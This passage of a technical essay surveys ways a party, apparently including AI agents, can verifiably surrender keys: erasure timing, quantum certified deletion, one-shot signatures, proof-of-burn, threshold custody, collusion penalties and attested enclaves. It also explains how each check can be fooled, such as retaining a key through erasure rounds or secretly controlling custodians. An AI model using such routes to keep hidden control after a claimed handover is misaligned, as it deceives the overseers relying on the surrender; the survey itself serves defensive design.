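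A device can pass these protocols while keeping a key. The protocols without isolation ran 71 timed rounds, enough to guarantee, except with probability one in a thousand, that 90% of the memory was erased. The other 10% of 8 KB could hold 25 keys of 32 bytes each. If the 8 KB consists of 256 blocks of 32 bytes, a device that keeps one key passes all 71 rounds about 76% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take about 1,765 rounds, or nearly three minutes on the CC2652, where the timed rounds of the seed protocols averaged about 93 milliseconds each.

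Light can travel almost 14,000 km and back in those 93 milliseconds, so a time limit loose enough for this Bluetooth link would admit a helper on another continent. The experiment measured how fast the protocols ran, and it doesn't show that they would have kept a helper out, though with better equipment they should. The EMV standard for payment cards, for example, already times exchanges of 32-bit packets to check that a card is nearby. The experiment also erased at most 8 KB of the device's 440 KB, because overwriting more risked destroying data that the program was using.

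### Deleting a message written in photons

All these tests leave the transferor free to copy its key beforehand. Quantum information prevents this. Its basic unit is the qubit, which can be a single photon. Alice can store a bit in the direction of a photon's polarization, using either of two encodings called bases. In the upright basis, vertical stands for 0 and horizontal for 1. In the diagonal basis, the two diagonal directions stand for 0 and 1. If Bob measures the photon in the basis Alice used, he gets her bit. If he uses the other basis, he gets 0 or 1 at random, and the photon no longer carries her bit. He can't tell from the photon which basis she used.

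Broadbent and Islam built certified deletion from this. With 1,000 photons, their scheme goes roughly as follows:

1. Alice chooses a random bit for each photon. She encodes 500 of them in the upright basis and 500 in the diagonal basis, in a random order, and sends them to Bob.
2. She hashes the 500 upright bits to get a shorter string, the mask. She combines the message with the mask and with another random string, flipping a bit of the message wherever exactly one of the two strings has a 1. She sends Bob the result as ordinary data.
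3. She keeps the decryption key, which includes the list of bases, the choice of hash function and the extra random string.
4. If Alice later gives Bob the key, he can read the message by measuring the upright photons in the upright basis, recalculating the mask and undoing the flips.
5. If Bob wants to delete the message instead, he measures all 1,000 photons in the diagonal basis and sends Alice the results. This is his certificate.
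6. Alice looks only at the 500 photons she prepared in the diagonal basis. If Bob's results match her bits there, apart from a few errors due to noise, she accepts.

The upright photons carry the mask and the diagonal ones serve as a check. Bob can't tell which are which, so he can't hold back only the upright ones, which he would need to read the message. Suppose he holds back 20 photons and invents their results. About 10 will be check photons, and he will get about half of those wrong. If Alice allowed no errors, he would escape notice about 0.3% of the time. Real equipment makes errors, so she has to allow some, and Bob may be able to keep a few photons. She therefore hashes the upright bits, so that knowing a few of the 500 reveals almost nothing about the mask.

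Bob might try something cleverer than holding photons back. Broadbent and Islam cover every possible strategy with an uncertainty relation, which, leaving out a small allowance for error, is

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n.

Here n is the number of photons, X is the string of bits they would give if measured in the upright basis, and Z is the string they would give in the diagonal basis. Z′ is Bob's certificate and E is everything else he has kept. The first term measures how hard it is to guess X from E, and the second measures how much more information is needed to reconstruct Z from Z′. If the certificate is nearly perfect, the second term is close to 0, so the first must be close to n. Bob can then do little better than guess the upright bits at random, however powerful his computer is.

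The scheme would fail if Bob could copy the photons, because he could then measure one set for the certificate and save the other. But a machine that correctly copies vertical and horizontal photons fails to copy diagonal ones. A diagonal photon is an equal combination of vertical and horizontal, and under quantum mechanics the machine acts on each part separately. It therefore produces the linked pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, where 0 is vertical and 1 is horizontal, instead of two diagonal photons. Measuring either photon in the diagonal basis gives a random result, so about half of Bob's check bits would be wrong.

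Broadbent and Islam suggest one use that is quite close to a surrender. Bob lends Alice money, and she agrees to repay it with 15% interest on a set date unless he recalls the loan sooner. She sends him an encrypted cheque and arranges for her computer to release the decryption key on that date. If Bob wants his money back early, he sends the deletion certificate, and Alice knows he can never cash the cheque.

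Bob must produce the certificate before he gets the decryption key. If he has both the key and the photons, he can use a quantum computer to decrypt the message, record it and reverse the calculation, which returns the photons to their original state. He can then measure them in the diagonal basis and send a valid certificate for a message he has already read.

### Keys that the holder can use first

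A transferor has usually been using its key, so a method that works only for an unread message is of limited value. In secure key leasing, the owner of a key gives someone else a quantum state that works as the key. The holder can sign or decrypt with it during the lease, then produces a certificate of deletion. Once the holder has produced a valid certificate, it can no longer sign or decrypt with that key by any method.

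Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption*, give the example of employees who sign on a company's behalf and later leave. Their paper builds leased keys for certain functions from states of the form

(|x⟩ + (−1)ᵇ|y⟩)/√2,

where x and y are random strings and b is a secret bit. Measuring the state directly gives x or y. Measuring it in the other basis gives a string d that satisfies an equation involving x, y and b, and destroys both x and y. Someone who has extracted x or y can still guess d, but will satisfy the equation only about half the time. A scheme that uses many such states can make the chance of guessing right throughout very small.

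Earlier schemes mostly considered a holder with one leased key. Kitagawa and colleagues asked what happens if a group of people lease many keys, return them all and pool what they learned. They found a general way to turn a digital signature scheme that is secure for one leased key into one that is secure for any feasible number. This matters because a transferor could lease several keys through its partners.

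Leasing can convince an observer that the holder has given up a key, but the lessor started with the key as ordinary data and may still have it. If the transferor is the lessor, the certificate doesn't prove that the transferor erased its own copy. If someone else is the lessor, the transferor may really have given up the key, but the successor does not have exclusive control.

One-shot signatures don't need a lessor. The signer generates a public key and a quantum signing key that can sign any one message. Signing destroys the quantum key, so even the person who made it can't sign a second message. Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed the idea in 2020 with a candidate design, but they retracted its security proof because of a fatal error. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gave the first construction proven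 secure under widely studied assumptions.

*Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning* (2026) explains why the signing key in Shmueli and Zhandry's scheme resists copying. Measuring the key gives a random element of a very large set, and that element can act as a signature. Measuring two copies would almost certainly give two different elements, and so two signatures, which the security proof rules out.

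Shmueli and Zhandry describe how to hand over quantum money with such keys, and the same steps could transfer control of other resources:

1. The successor makes a new one-shot key and publishes its public part.
2. The transferor signs that public part with its own one-shot key, which destroys it.
3. The successor keeps the signature as proof of its title. To pass control on, it signs the next holder's public key in the same way.

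*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) calls this a delegation chain. The parties send one another only ordinary data, and anyone can check the signatures.

A one-shot signature that names the successor shows an observer that the transferor no longer has the key and never gave anyone a working copy, which an ordinary signature can't show. It also shows that the transferor hadn't already signed the resources over to someone else, since that would have used up the key. The observer can establish all this by checking the signature, without having watched the transferor beforehand.

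The arrangement works only if whoever controls the resources in practice, such as a bank or a ledger, recognizes the chain of signatures as the only source of authority. It also needs shared public parameters, and whoever generates them must be honest or have destroyed the secrets behind them. Shmueli and Zhandry's proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that no known version resistant to quantum computers is based on well-studied assumptions.

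### Testing for copies without destroying the key

A successor that has received a quantum key may need to show, months later, that nobody else has it. A deletion certificate is a poor way to do this because producing one destroys the key. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) introduced a test that leaves the quantum data intact. The test is meant for a customer whose storage provider has had a break-in and who wants to know whether the thief copied any data. The customer needs only an ordinary computer, though the provider needs a quantum one.

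If a decryption key is a quantum state that nobody can copy, the observer can test whether the agent still has it by encrypting a random message and asking the successor to decrypt it. A correct answer shows that nobody else has a working key.

For stored data, the customer gets the provider to prepare a second quantum state whose details only the customer knows. The provider combines it with the stored state, measures the second state and reports the result. The customer checks that the result belongs to a secret set. The measurement also changes the stored state in a way the customer knows how to correct. Goyal and Raizes proved that if the provider passes, a thief who left with part of the quantum state can't recover the message, even with the decryption key and unlimited computing power. The customer can repeat the test as often as necessary. Goyal and Raizes also built a version for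 signature tokens, each of which can sign one message on somebody else's behalf. This version lets the holder prove it still has the token without using it up.

Passing the test shows that only one working key exists, but not necessarily who has it. The successor might be forwarding each question to the transferor and returning the transferor's answers, a weakness the ordinary signature test also has. The observer would have to rule that out separately, perhaps by timing the replies.

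In Goyal and Raizes's version, only someone with a secret verification key can run the test. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) shows how to make that key public so that anyone can run it. This helps when a surrender must convince many observers who don't trust one another. The paper also shows, more generally, how an ordinary computer can check a quantum state using a single copy, and leave a good copy almost undisturbed. Earlier methods needed many copies and destroyed them all.

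### Observers without quantum equipment

In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Bob's certificate is ordinary data, but Alice needs a device that prepares photons and a channel to send them through. Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed that requirement. Alice can stay on an ordinary computer throughout, with Bob preparing the quantum state on her instructions:

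1. Alice publishes a function f for which every output comes from exactly two inputs. She keeps a trapdoor, a secret that lets her find both inputs from the output. Without it, finding such a pair is infeasible.
2. Bob runs f on a combination of all possible inputs and measures the output, y. He is left with a combination of the two inputs that lead to y, which Alice can work out and he can't.
3. Through a further exchange of ordinary messages, Bob's state acquires a plus or minus sign between its two parts. Alice can calculate which sign it is, and she uses it to mask one bit of her message. She encrypts the masked bit and the trapdoor, and sends them to Bob.
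4. To delete the bit, Bob measures his state and gets one of the two inputs. This wipes out the sign, and with it any chance of removing the mask.

The input is Bob's certificate. Anyone, not just Alice, can check it by applying f to it and seeing whether the result is y. Kalai and Raizes also designed an exchange that lets Alice retrieve her message while deleting it from Bob's machine.

This guarantee is weaker than Broadbent and Islam's, which holds against any amount of computing power. It assumes that learning with errors, a problem that involves solving equations containing small random mistakes, is hard for quantum computers. Bob can record all the ordinary messages, which together determine the quantum state, so someone who could solve the problem might reconstruct the state even after Bob had deleted the original. Kalai and Raizes therefore think that permanent secrecy is unlikely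 to be possible with only ordinary communication.

### Old keys and missing machines

All these quantum guarantees cover only a secret that the transferor received as a quantum state and never read out. They don't cover today's bank passwords and Bitcoin keys, because the holders already have them as ordinary data. An agent that expects to surrender a resource one day would need to have it placed under a quantum key from the beginning.

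Some of the equipment needed is much closer to ready than the rest. Broadbent and Islam's scheme involves preparing and measuring only one qubit at a time, and it tolerates some noise. They considered it feasible with 2019 technology, and it uses much the same encodings as quantum key distribution, a method of sharing secret keys with photons. But Bob also has to store the photons until he decides whether to delete the message, because measuring them on arrival would already make that choice. Storing photons for months is much harder than measuring them.

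Leased keys, one-shot signatures and the tests for copies demand far more, generally a quantum computer that can run cryptographic calculations on fragile quantum states. The holder must then preserve the key for as long as the key controls anything. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) reports that Shmueli and Zhandry's signing keys need a number of qubits proportional to λ¹², where λ sets the level of security. At the common choice of λ = 128, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ qubits before any constant factor. The 2025 paper offers a more efficient design that can sign a long message in one go, but it too is a mathematical construction that nobody can yet use to control a bank account.

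## Keys that no one ever held whole

A transferor can't prove that it kept no copy of a key it has known. If it never knew the key, it had nothing to copy, so the observer only has to find out how the key was created. In some cases, the way someone produced a public key shows that she can't know the matching private key.

### Proving ignorance

Deshpande and Kalai (2018), in *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*, ask whether a person can prove that she doesn't know the solution to a problem. She can't if somebody else supplies the problem, because a person who knows the solution can behave exactly like one who doesn't. In their version, the prover therefore generates a new problem herself, together with a proof that she doesn't know its solution.

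Suppose everyone accepts that nobody knows the private key behind a certain public key Y. The prover picks a random number r, calculates Z = Y + rG, where G is the fixed public point, and publishes Z and r so that anyone can check the sum. If she knew the private key z behind Z, she could compute z − r, which is the private key behind Y because (z − r)G = Z − rG = Y. Since nobody knows Y's private key, she can't know Z's either.

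Deshpande and Kalai's method covers a broad class of problems with two properties. It must be possible to turn any particular problem into a random one whose solution would also solve the original, as adding rG does here, and random problems of that kind must be hard. The prover can write her proof without exchanging messages with the observer, but both need a common reference string, a piece of public data that they trust.

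In the illustration, Y is that data. If whoever supplied Y had first picked a private key y and calculated Y from it, they could work out z as y + r. The proof about Z is therefore only as good as the evidence that nobody knows the key to Y. Deriving the public data from a phrase is one way to get such evidence.

### Coins that nobody can spend

A common type of Bitcoin address encodes the hash of a public key. To spend the coins there, the owner reveals a public key with that hash and signs with the matching private key. But anyone can make an address from a string of the right length without starting from a key. One such address encodes all zeros, and it had received more than 50,000 transactions when Karantias, Kiayias and Zindros described it in *Proof-of-Burn*. Spending those coins would require finding a public key whose 160-bit hash is all zeros, which would take about 10⁴⁸ attempts.

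An innocuous phrase such as "I give up these coins" works as well. Karantias and colleagues hash the phrase and flip the last bit of the result to get the address. The observer repeats the calculation to check that the address came from the phrase. Without the flipped bit, a cheat could use one of her own public keys as the phrase and get an ordinary address that she could spend from. The flipped bit means she would need a phrase and a public key whose hashes differ only in the last bit. Even someone who learned to forge signatures could not spend the coins, because they would still have no public key with the right hash.

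Cheating is much easier if the cheat picks the phrase. The cheat can then compare many phrases with many keys, and should expect a match after roughly 10²⁴ attempts. If the observer picks the phrase, the cheat has to match one particular hash, which takes about 10⁴⁸ attempts. An observer with a lot at stake should therefore supply the phrase.

People call this a proof of burn. To help start a new currency called Counterparty, users burned more than 2,130 bitcoins, then worth $1.7 million. A transferor could burn money in the same way, or a token that carries a right, such as the right to change a program's settings. But nobody, including the successor, can use what the transferor burns.

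### Ceremonies that leave nobody with the secret

Some systems need specially structured public data that can only be produced using a secret. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the details of payments, launched in 2016 with data of this kind. Anyone who learned the secret could counterfeit coins, perhaps undetected. One trusted person could have generated the data and destroyed the secret, but the security company NCC Group points out that the chance to counterfeit large sums would give that person a good reason to cheat.

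Zcash's developers divided the work of generating a secret among six people in different places, in a procedure they called a ceremony. According to the Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, each participant generated a private piece, used it to calculate a public piece, and then deleted the private piece. The six combined only the public pieces, so the whole secret never existed anywhere. Assembling it would require all six private pieces.

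The participants used new computers and removed the radio hardware before switching them on. They carried messages to and from these machines on write-once DVDs, which left a permanent record to examine if someone later discovered a flaw. One participant was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been skeptical of the procedure. Another used the name "John Dobbertin", and in 2022 Edward Snowden revealed that he was Dobbertin (Locke, 2022, *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*).

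The organizer, one of the six, admitted he couldn't prove any of this to outsiders. All six could have colluded, staged the video recordings and secretly kept their pieces. He had chosen the other five because he trusted them, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know them.

There were only six participants because the protocol was complex and needed many rounds of messages, as Vitalik Buterin (2022), a co-founder of Ethereum, explains in *How do trusted setups work?*. In newer protocols the participants take turns, so far more people can join. Ethereum held a ceremony of this kind in 2023, called the KZG ceremony, to prepare for an upgrade. Its purpose was to produce a list of points τG, τ²G, τ³G and so on, without anyone knowing the number τ. In outline, it worked like this:

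1. The first participant picks a random secret a and publishes aG, a²G, a³G and so on.
2. The second picks a secret b and multiplies the first entry by b, the second by b² and the third by b³. The list is now abG, (ab)²G, (ab)³G and so on. She can do this without knowing a.
3. She publishes the new list and passes it to the next participant, who does the same with another secret.
4. Each participant destroys their own secret after using it.

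The final τ is the product of all the secrets. Someone who knows all but one of them still doesn't know τ, because the missing secret could be almost any number.

The Ethereum Foundation (2023) argued that the ceremony's credibility depended on having many contributions of different kinds. It later reported that the ceremony ran for 208 days and collected 141,416 contributions (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). Anyone can download the 242 MB transcript and check it. The transcript doesn't show whether a given participant destroyed their secret, but the full secret can't be reconstructed if at least one of them did.

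Suppose each participant independently keeps their secret, instead of deleting it, with probability 0.9. The probability that all of them keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, for six participants and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, for 100. A large enough group is therefore safe even if nearly everyone in it is dishonest.

This works only if the participants act independently. The Ethereum Foundation found that many contributions came from linked addresses under one person's control, and it warns against counting each entry on the list as a separate person. If only six people had made all 141,416 contributions, the probability would be back at 0.53. A shared weakness has a similar effect. If there is a 1% chance that everybody used software that leaked their secrets, the chance that someone can reconstruct τ is at least 1%, however many people take part.

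Partly for this reason, the Ethereum Foundation set aside two weeks for 14 special contributions that used different equipment and sources of randomness, including a satellite, a chemical explosion and a marble machine. Some participants also wiped and destroyed their hardware.

An observer who takes part can ignore most of these doubts. It generates its secret on a computer it trusts, destroys the secret and checks that the transcript includes its contribution. It then knows that nobody can reconstruct τ, even if all the other participants colluded. A transferor that has to convince five rivals can invite all five to contribute, so that each needs to trust only itself. An observer who arrives later has to trust at least one of the participants.

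Ceremonies suit a secret that nobody will need again. But a successor has to be able to sign with its key, so the key must be usable even though no one holds it whole.

### Splitting a key that has to work

Threshold sharing splits a key into n shares so that any t of them can use it and fewer than t reveal nothing. The standard method, Shamir secret sharing, hides the key in a polynomial. Suppose that the key is 12 and that any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. In this small example, all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 17. The person who splits the key, known as the dealer, picks two random numbers, say 3 and 1, and uses them to form

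p(x) = 12 + 3x + x².

The key is p(0), and custodian number i receives p(i).

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 16 | 5 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with the formula 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3). This gives 48 − 15 + 13 = 46, which leaves a remainder of 12. Other groups of three use different multipliers.

If only custodians 1 and 2 pool their shares, they know that the key is 33 + p(3), but p(3) is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible values. The key is therefore equally likely to be any of the 17, and the two custodians know no more about it than a stranger does. Real systems use a prime number of around 77 digits in place of 17.

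The weak point is the dealer, who knows the whole key. If the transferor is the dealer, it can split the key in front of the observer and still keep a copy. Distributed key generation does away with the dealer. Stengele, Raiber and colleagues (2021), in *ETHTID*, use it for a council that has to guard a decryption key until a fixed date. A simple version works as follows:

1. Each custodian picks a secret number and hides it in a random polynomial of its own.
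2. It keeps one share of this number and sends one to each of the other custodians.
3. Each custodian adds up the shares it now has, one from each polynomial. The total is its share of the sum of all the secret numbers, and that sum is the key.
4. Each custodian also multiplies its secret number by G and publishes the result. Adding these points together gives the public key.

If five custodians pick 4, 9, 16, 2 and 15, the sum is 46 and the key is again 12, but none of them knows it. A dishonest custodian might send faulty shares to leave the group with a key that doesn't work. Each custodian therefore publishes the coefficients of its polynomial multiplied by G, so that recipients can check their shares without learning the polynomial. In Stengele and colleagues' system, a custodian who sends a faulty share loses its deposit. Stengele and colleagues found that the system could run on Ethereum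 with more than 200 members.

The custodians can use the key for years without ever putting it together in one place. In the BLS signature scheme, for example, a signature is a point calculated from the message and multiplied by the private key. Each custodian multiplies the point by its own share, and anyone can combine three of the results into the signature, using the same multipliers as before.

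To surrender its coins, the transferor has the custodians generate a new key in this way and moves the coins to it. The custodians then sign only what the successor's known policy allows. Splitting the transferor's old key would not help, because the transferor has already held it whole.

The observer could also be a custodian. If all five shares are needed, an observer who holds one knows that nobody can use the key without its help, which is as strong as the guarantee it gets from joining a ceremony. But it can then block everything the successor does, and if it loses its share, the resources are permanently lost. If any three of the five are enough, the observer has to trust two of the other custodians.

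Suppose that each custodian has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The probability that at least three of the five are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%.

The observer is therefore much safer than it would be with a single custodian, who would be corrupt 10% of the time.

### New custodians and old shares

A successor may have to last for decades, and a thief who steals one share a year will have enough after three years. *Proactive secret sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, describes how to renew the shares regularly without changing the key. The custodians jointly generate a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, and each adds its value at their own x to their share. In the example, adding 11x + x² changes the shares from 16, 5, 13, 6 and 1 to 11, 14, 4, 15 and 13. The first three new shares give 33 − 42 + 4 = −5, which is again the key,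 12. A thief with the old share of custodian 1 and the new shares of custodians 2 and 3 gets 48 − 42 + 4 = 10 instead of 12.

Custodians can pass the key to an entirely new group in much the same way. Each old custodian splits its own share among the new ones, who combine the pieces they receive.

However, any three of the original shares still give 12, so at least three of the five old custodians have to erase theirs. *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* (Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues, 2026), which seeks to avoid this requirement, notes that renewal schemes commonly assume that custodians can erase old data securely. The observer can't verify that they did, for the same reasons it can't verify a transferor's erasure.

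The problem is milder here, because three former custodians must all keep their shares and cooperate, but it grows with each handover. If every former custodian has an independent 10% chance of keeping a share and being willing to misuse it, a retired group of five has a 0.86% chance of including at least three such people, and the chance that at least one of ten such groups does is 8.2%. The new custodians can avoid this by moving any coins to a fresh key, but they may be unable to replace a key that outsiders use to identify the successor.

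### Custodians who are not really separate

The 0.86% figure is wrong if one owner controls all five custodians. If that owner has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the group has the same 10% chance, and if the owner is the transferor, it never gave up control. An observer who sees a 5% chance that the transferor secretly runs all five should put the total risk at about 5.8%, most of it from that suspicion.

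Multichain ran a bridge, a service that locks assets on one ledger and issues tokens for them on another. Several computers, called nodes, jointly controlled the locked assets. In the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a customer claimed that Multichain had promised in its user agreement that the nodes were "incapable of one-person control".

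On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun. In a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the rest of the team said the node operators had lost access to their servers. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in to it. On 7 July, more than $127 million in assets left Multichain's bridge.

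The customer, Fantom Foundation, argued that this was possible because Zhaojun had ultimate control of the assets. The court awarded Fantom about $2.2 million, but Multichain did not defend the case, so the court relied mainly on Fantom's account and made no finding about who was to blame.

Customers could not have discovered the problem by examining signatures, because the software splits a key the same way whether the machines belong to five people or to one. The security researcher Mikko Ohtamaa told DL News that people could easily have found out that the bridge depended on a single cloud account or company. They would have had to ask who paid for the servers and who could log in to them. An observer can do better by appointing some of the custodians. If it appoints three of the five and chooses well, the transferor can't gather enough shares even if it controls the other two.

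The Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity, had custodians from more than one organization when it was robbed. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them, and a separate organization, Axie DAO, ran another.

In November 2021, Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked Axie DAO for help, and Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. On 23 March 2022, an attacker who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used that permission to get the fifth signature and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw ether.

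The old permission was an override, and counting copies of keys would not have revealed it. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each organization, the chance of getting five signatures from nine separate organizations is about 0.09%. The chance rises to 4.1% if Sky Mavis runs four of the validators and the other five are run separately, because the attacker then needs only Sky Mavis and one other. With the forgotten permission, it is 10%, the same as if Sky Mavis had run the bridge alone.

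Ronin originally required only five signatures because some validators had trouble keeping up with the ledger. After the theft, it raised the number to eight. That makes theft harder, but two broken validators can now stop all withdrawals.

### Collusion that leaves no trace

Custodians who really are separate can still collude. If three out of five send one another their shares, they have the key, and nobody else sees any sign of it. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, point out that the person who shared the secret can't detect this, let alone prove it to a judge.

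A transferor that regrets its surrender could try to regain its resources by buying shares of the key from the servers that hold them. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises for shares on the internet, pays each server well and promises it immunity.

The dealer can sign each share so that a signed share found with someone other than its custodian is proof of a leak, but colluders can remove the signatures before they exchange shares. They can also use multi-party computation, which lets several computers work out a result together without showing one another their inputs. The colluders then learn what they wanted to know without any of them having another's share to show a judge. Signed shares would also let a dishonest dealer frame an innocent custodian, since the dealer has copies of them all.

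In Dziembowski and colleagues' solution, recovering the secret requires an enormous number of hash calculations. A single machine can do these quickly, but multi-party computation is far too slow. At least one colluder therefore has to do the hashing on its own machine, and its record of the calculations is evidence against the others.

Before receiving their shares, the custodians pay deposits into a program on a public ledger that acts as the judge. A colluder can betray its partners by submitting the record to the program, which then confiscates a partner's deposit. Dziembowski and colleagues proved that if colluders recover the secret, at least one of them can produce this evidence, and that the dealer and all the other custodians together can't frame an honest one.

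The method relies on nobody being able to do all that hashing quickly through multi-party computation. The original version also relied on colluders being unable to use a third party they all trusted, but Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) have since designed a version that remains secure when they can.

Neither version helps if one owner controls enough shares to recover the secret, because that owner has no partner who could betray it. Snitching would have been useless at Multichain for this reason. The method is also meant for secrets that the custodians will eventually publish, such as sealed bids, and the evidence means nothing after publication. It could protect a key that must stay unused until a certain date, but not one that signs payments every day.

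Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, rely on the custodians' self-interest and make no assumptions about how they collude. The first custodian to prove that it knows something about the secret gets a reward, and the others pay a penalty. Anyone who expects a partner to report first has good reason to stay out. With three-of-five sharing, this works as long as no more than one custodian would collude regardless of the penalty. If two would, a third can join them, report first and collect the reward.

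This rule also penalizes the two custodians who had nothing to do with the collusion. To avoid that, Gong and colleagues restrict which groups can use the key. In one example with seven custodians, only seven of the 35 possible groups of three can use it, and any two custodians belong to exactly one of those groups. If custodians 1 and 4 report, their partner must have been custodian 5, so only custodian 5 is penalized. The full rules are more complicated because several groups might collude at once. But the absence of as few as three custodians can make the key unusable, compared with five under ordinary three-of-seven sharing. The restricted version is also certain to deter collusion only if every custodian acts out of self-interest.

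All these deterrents need a large enough penalty. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *When One Leak Pays Forever* that the penalty must cover everything a leaked key will ever be worth to the colluders. Suppose five custodians guard the key to sealed bids in 52 weekly auctions, and reading the bids early is worth $1 million each week. If the same key protects every auction, a leak in the first week is worth $52 million. Any three custodians must together stand to lose at least that much, so each has to deposit about $17.3 million, for a total of about $87 million. With a new key every week, a leak is worth only $1 million, and deposits of about $333,000 each are enough.

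These figures hold only if every leak becomes public. If investigators trace only one leak in ten, the penalties must be ten times as large. An observer has little evidence of the actual fraction, because it will never hear about the successful deals.

The deposits can stay small under a long-lived key if each custodian keeps its share inside a hardware module that decrypts only the current week's bids. But Lin and colleagues point out that a custodian who can't extract its share could still hand the whole module to the buyer. The custodians must therefore also be able to cancel and replace the modules once a leak becomes public.

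## Keys sealed in attested hardware

A hardware module that signs only what its rules allow, and that its owner can't open, could do a committee's job on one machine. Many server processors already offer something close to this, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. It is a protected area of the processor where a program runs isolated from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the machine's administrator. The processor also encrypts the program's memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

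If the successor's program generates its private key inside an enclave and never releases it, the transferor can't copy it. The hardware can sign a statement of which program is running, a process called remote attestation, so the observer doesn't have to watch the key being generated. Remote attestation replaces the witnesses in Tim Freeman's factory.

### From a program's hash to the manufacturer's signature

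The procedure for Intel's TDX, which Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe in detail, goes roughly as follows when the program is a successor:

1. The transferor publishes the source code of the successor's program.
2. The processor loads the compiled program into a protected virtual machine and records a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The program picks a random private key inside the virtual machine and calculates the public key.
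4. The program asks the processor for a report. It may add 64 bytes of its own, which is enough for a hash of the public key and a random number that the observer has just chosen.
5. An enclave that Intel supplies checks the report and signs it with an attestation key.
6. Another Intel enclave vouches for the attestation key, using a key that belongs to that particular processor. Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key.
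7. The observer follows the signatures back to Intel, compiles the source code, hashes the result and compares it with the measurement.

If everything matches, a genuine Intel processor was running that exact program when the program supplied that public key. The observer still has to read the source code to check that the program creates the key itself and has no instruction to export it.

The random number stops a cheat from reusing an old report, and the public key stops it from passing off somebody else's report as its own. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains that if a cheat forwards a genuine report from a different machine, the key in the report won't match the cheat's own key. If the cheat also relays the encrypted messages to that machine, it can't read them, because the private key stays in the enclave.

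The comparison in the last step requires that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same bytes. This often fails for the software that starts the machine. Google publishes that software for its TDX machines as a signed file without the source code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a network on this hardware. An observer can confirm that a machine is using Google's file, but would have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.

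A host can also start the same program twice. This is harmless if each copy generates its own key, because the observer can ignore any key it hasn't approved. It's more of a problem if the program saves its key and records to disk so that it can survive a restart. The host might then run two copies with the same key, or restart the program from last week's records. A successor allowed to spend 10 coins a week could spend 10, lose its record of the payment and spend another 10. It can prevent this by checking a public ledger for its past payments, as long as the host can't give it an outdated copy.

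### Keys that come with rules

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet around encumbered keys. A program generates such a key and enforces rules about its use, so that no user or administrator ever knows it. Two functions describe the rules:

- Γ(P, m, s) is 1 if person P may have message m signed when the system is in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- β(P, Γ, Γ′, s) is 1 if P may replace the rules Γ with new rules Γ′, and 0 otherwise.

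Liquefaction's main purpose was to show that people can trade things that are supposed to be untransferable. An investor whose tokens are locked for a year can sell them immediately by selling the right to use the key. A voter can sell a vote, because the buyer can be sure the voter won't use the same key to vote the other way. The working version runs on Oasis Sapphire, a ledger that runs on computers with enclaves and has its own protection against restarts from old records.

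The same functions can describe a surrender. The transferor sets Γ to 0 for itself on every message, and to 1 for the successor on messages that the known policy allows. But β determines whether the surrender is irrevocable. If β allows the transferor to restore the old rules, the transferor can regain control at any time, even though Γ is currently 0 for all its requests. An observer therefore has to check both functions.

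A surrender can also be partial. Schelling's buyer could put his money under the control of a key that can't sign a payment of more than $16,000 to the seller. He would then not need a bet with a third party, whom the seller could bribe, but he would also have to show that he has no other money.

Liquefaction leaves no direct trace on the ledger, so an observer can't tell from an account's history whether its key is encumbered. Austgen and colleagues point out that someone with access to an encumbered key can encumber that access and divide it among other people without the wallet detecting it. A successor that appears to control a wallet might have rented out its control to the transferor.

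Companies already sell a simpler version of this to people who run AI agents. Turnkey, one of the services in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), keeps keys in enclaves that sign a transaction only if it passes a policy check. This protects owners from a hacked agent. Convincing an outsider that the owner can't interfere is harder, because it requires removing every way the owner could regain control.

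### TEE_HEE and its Twitter account

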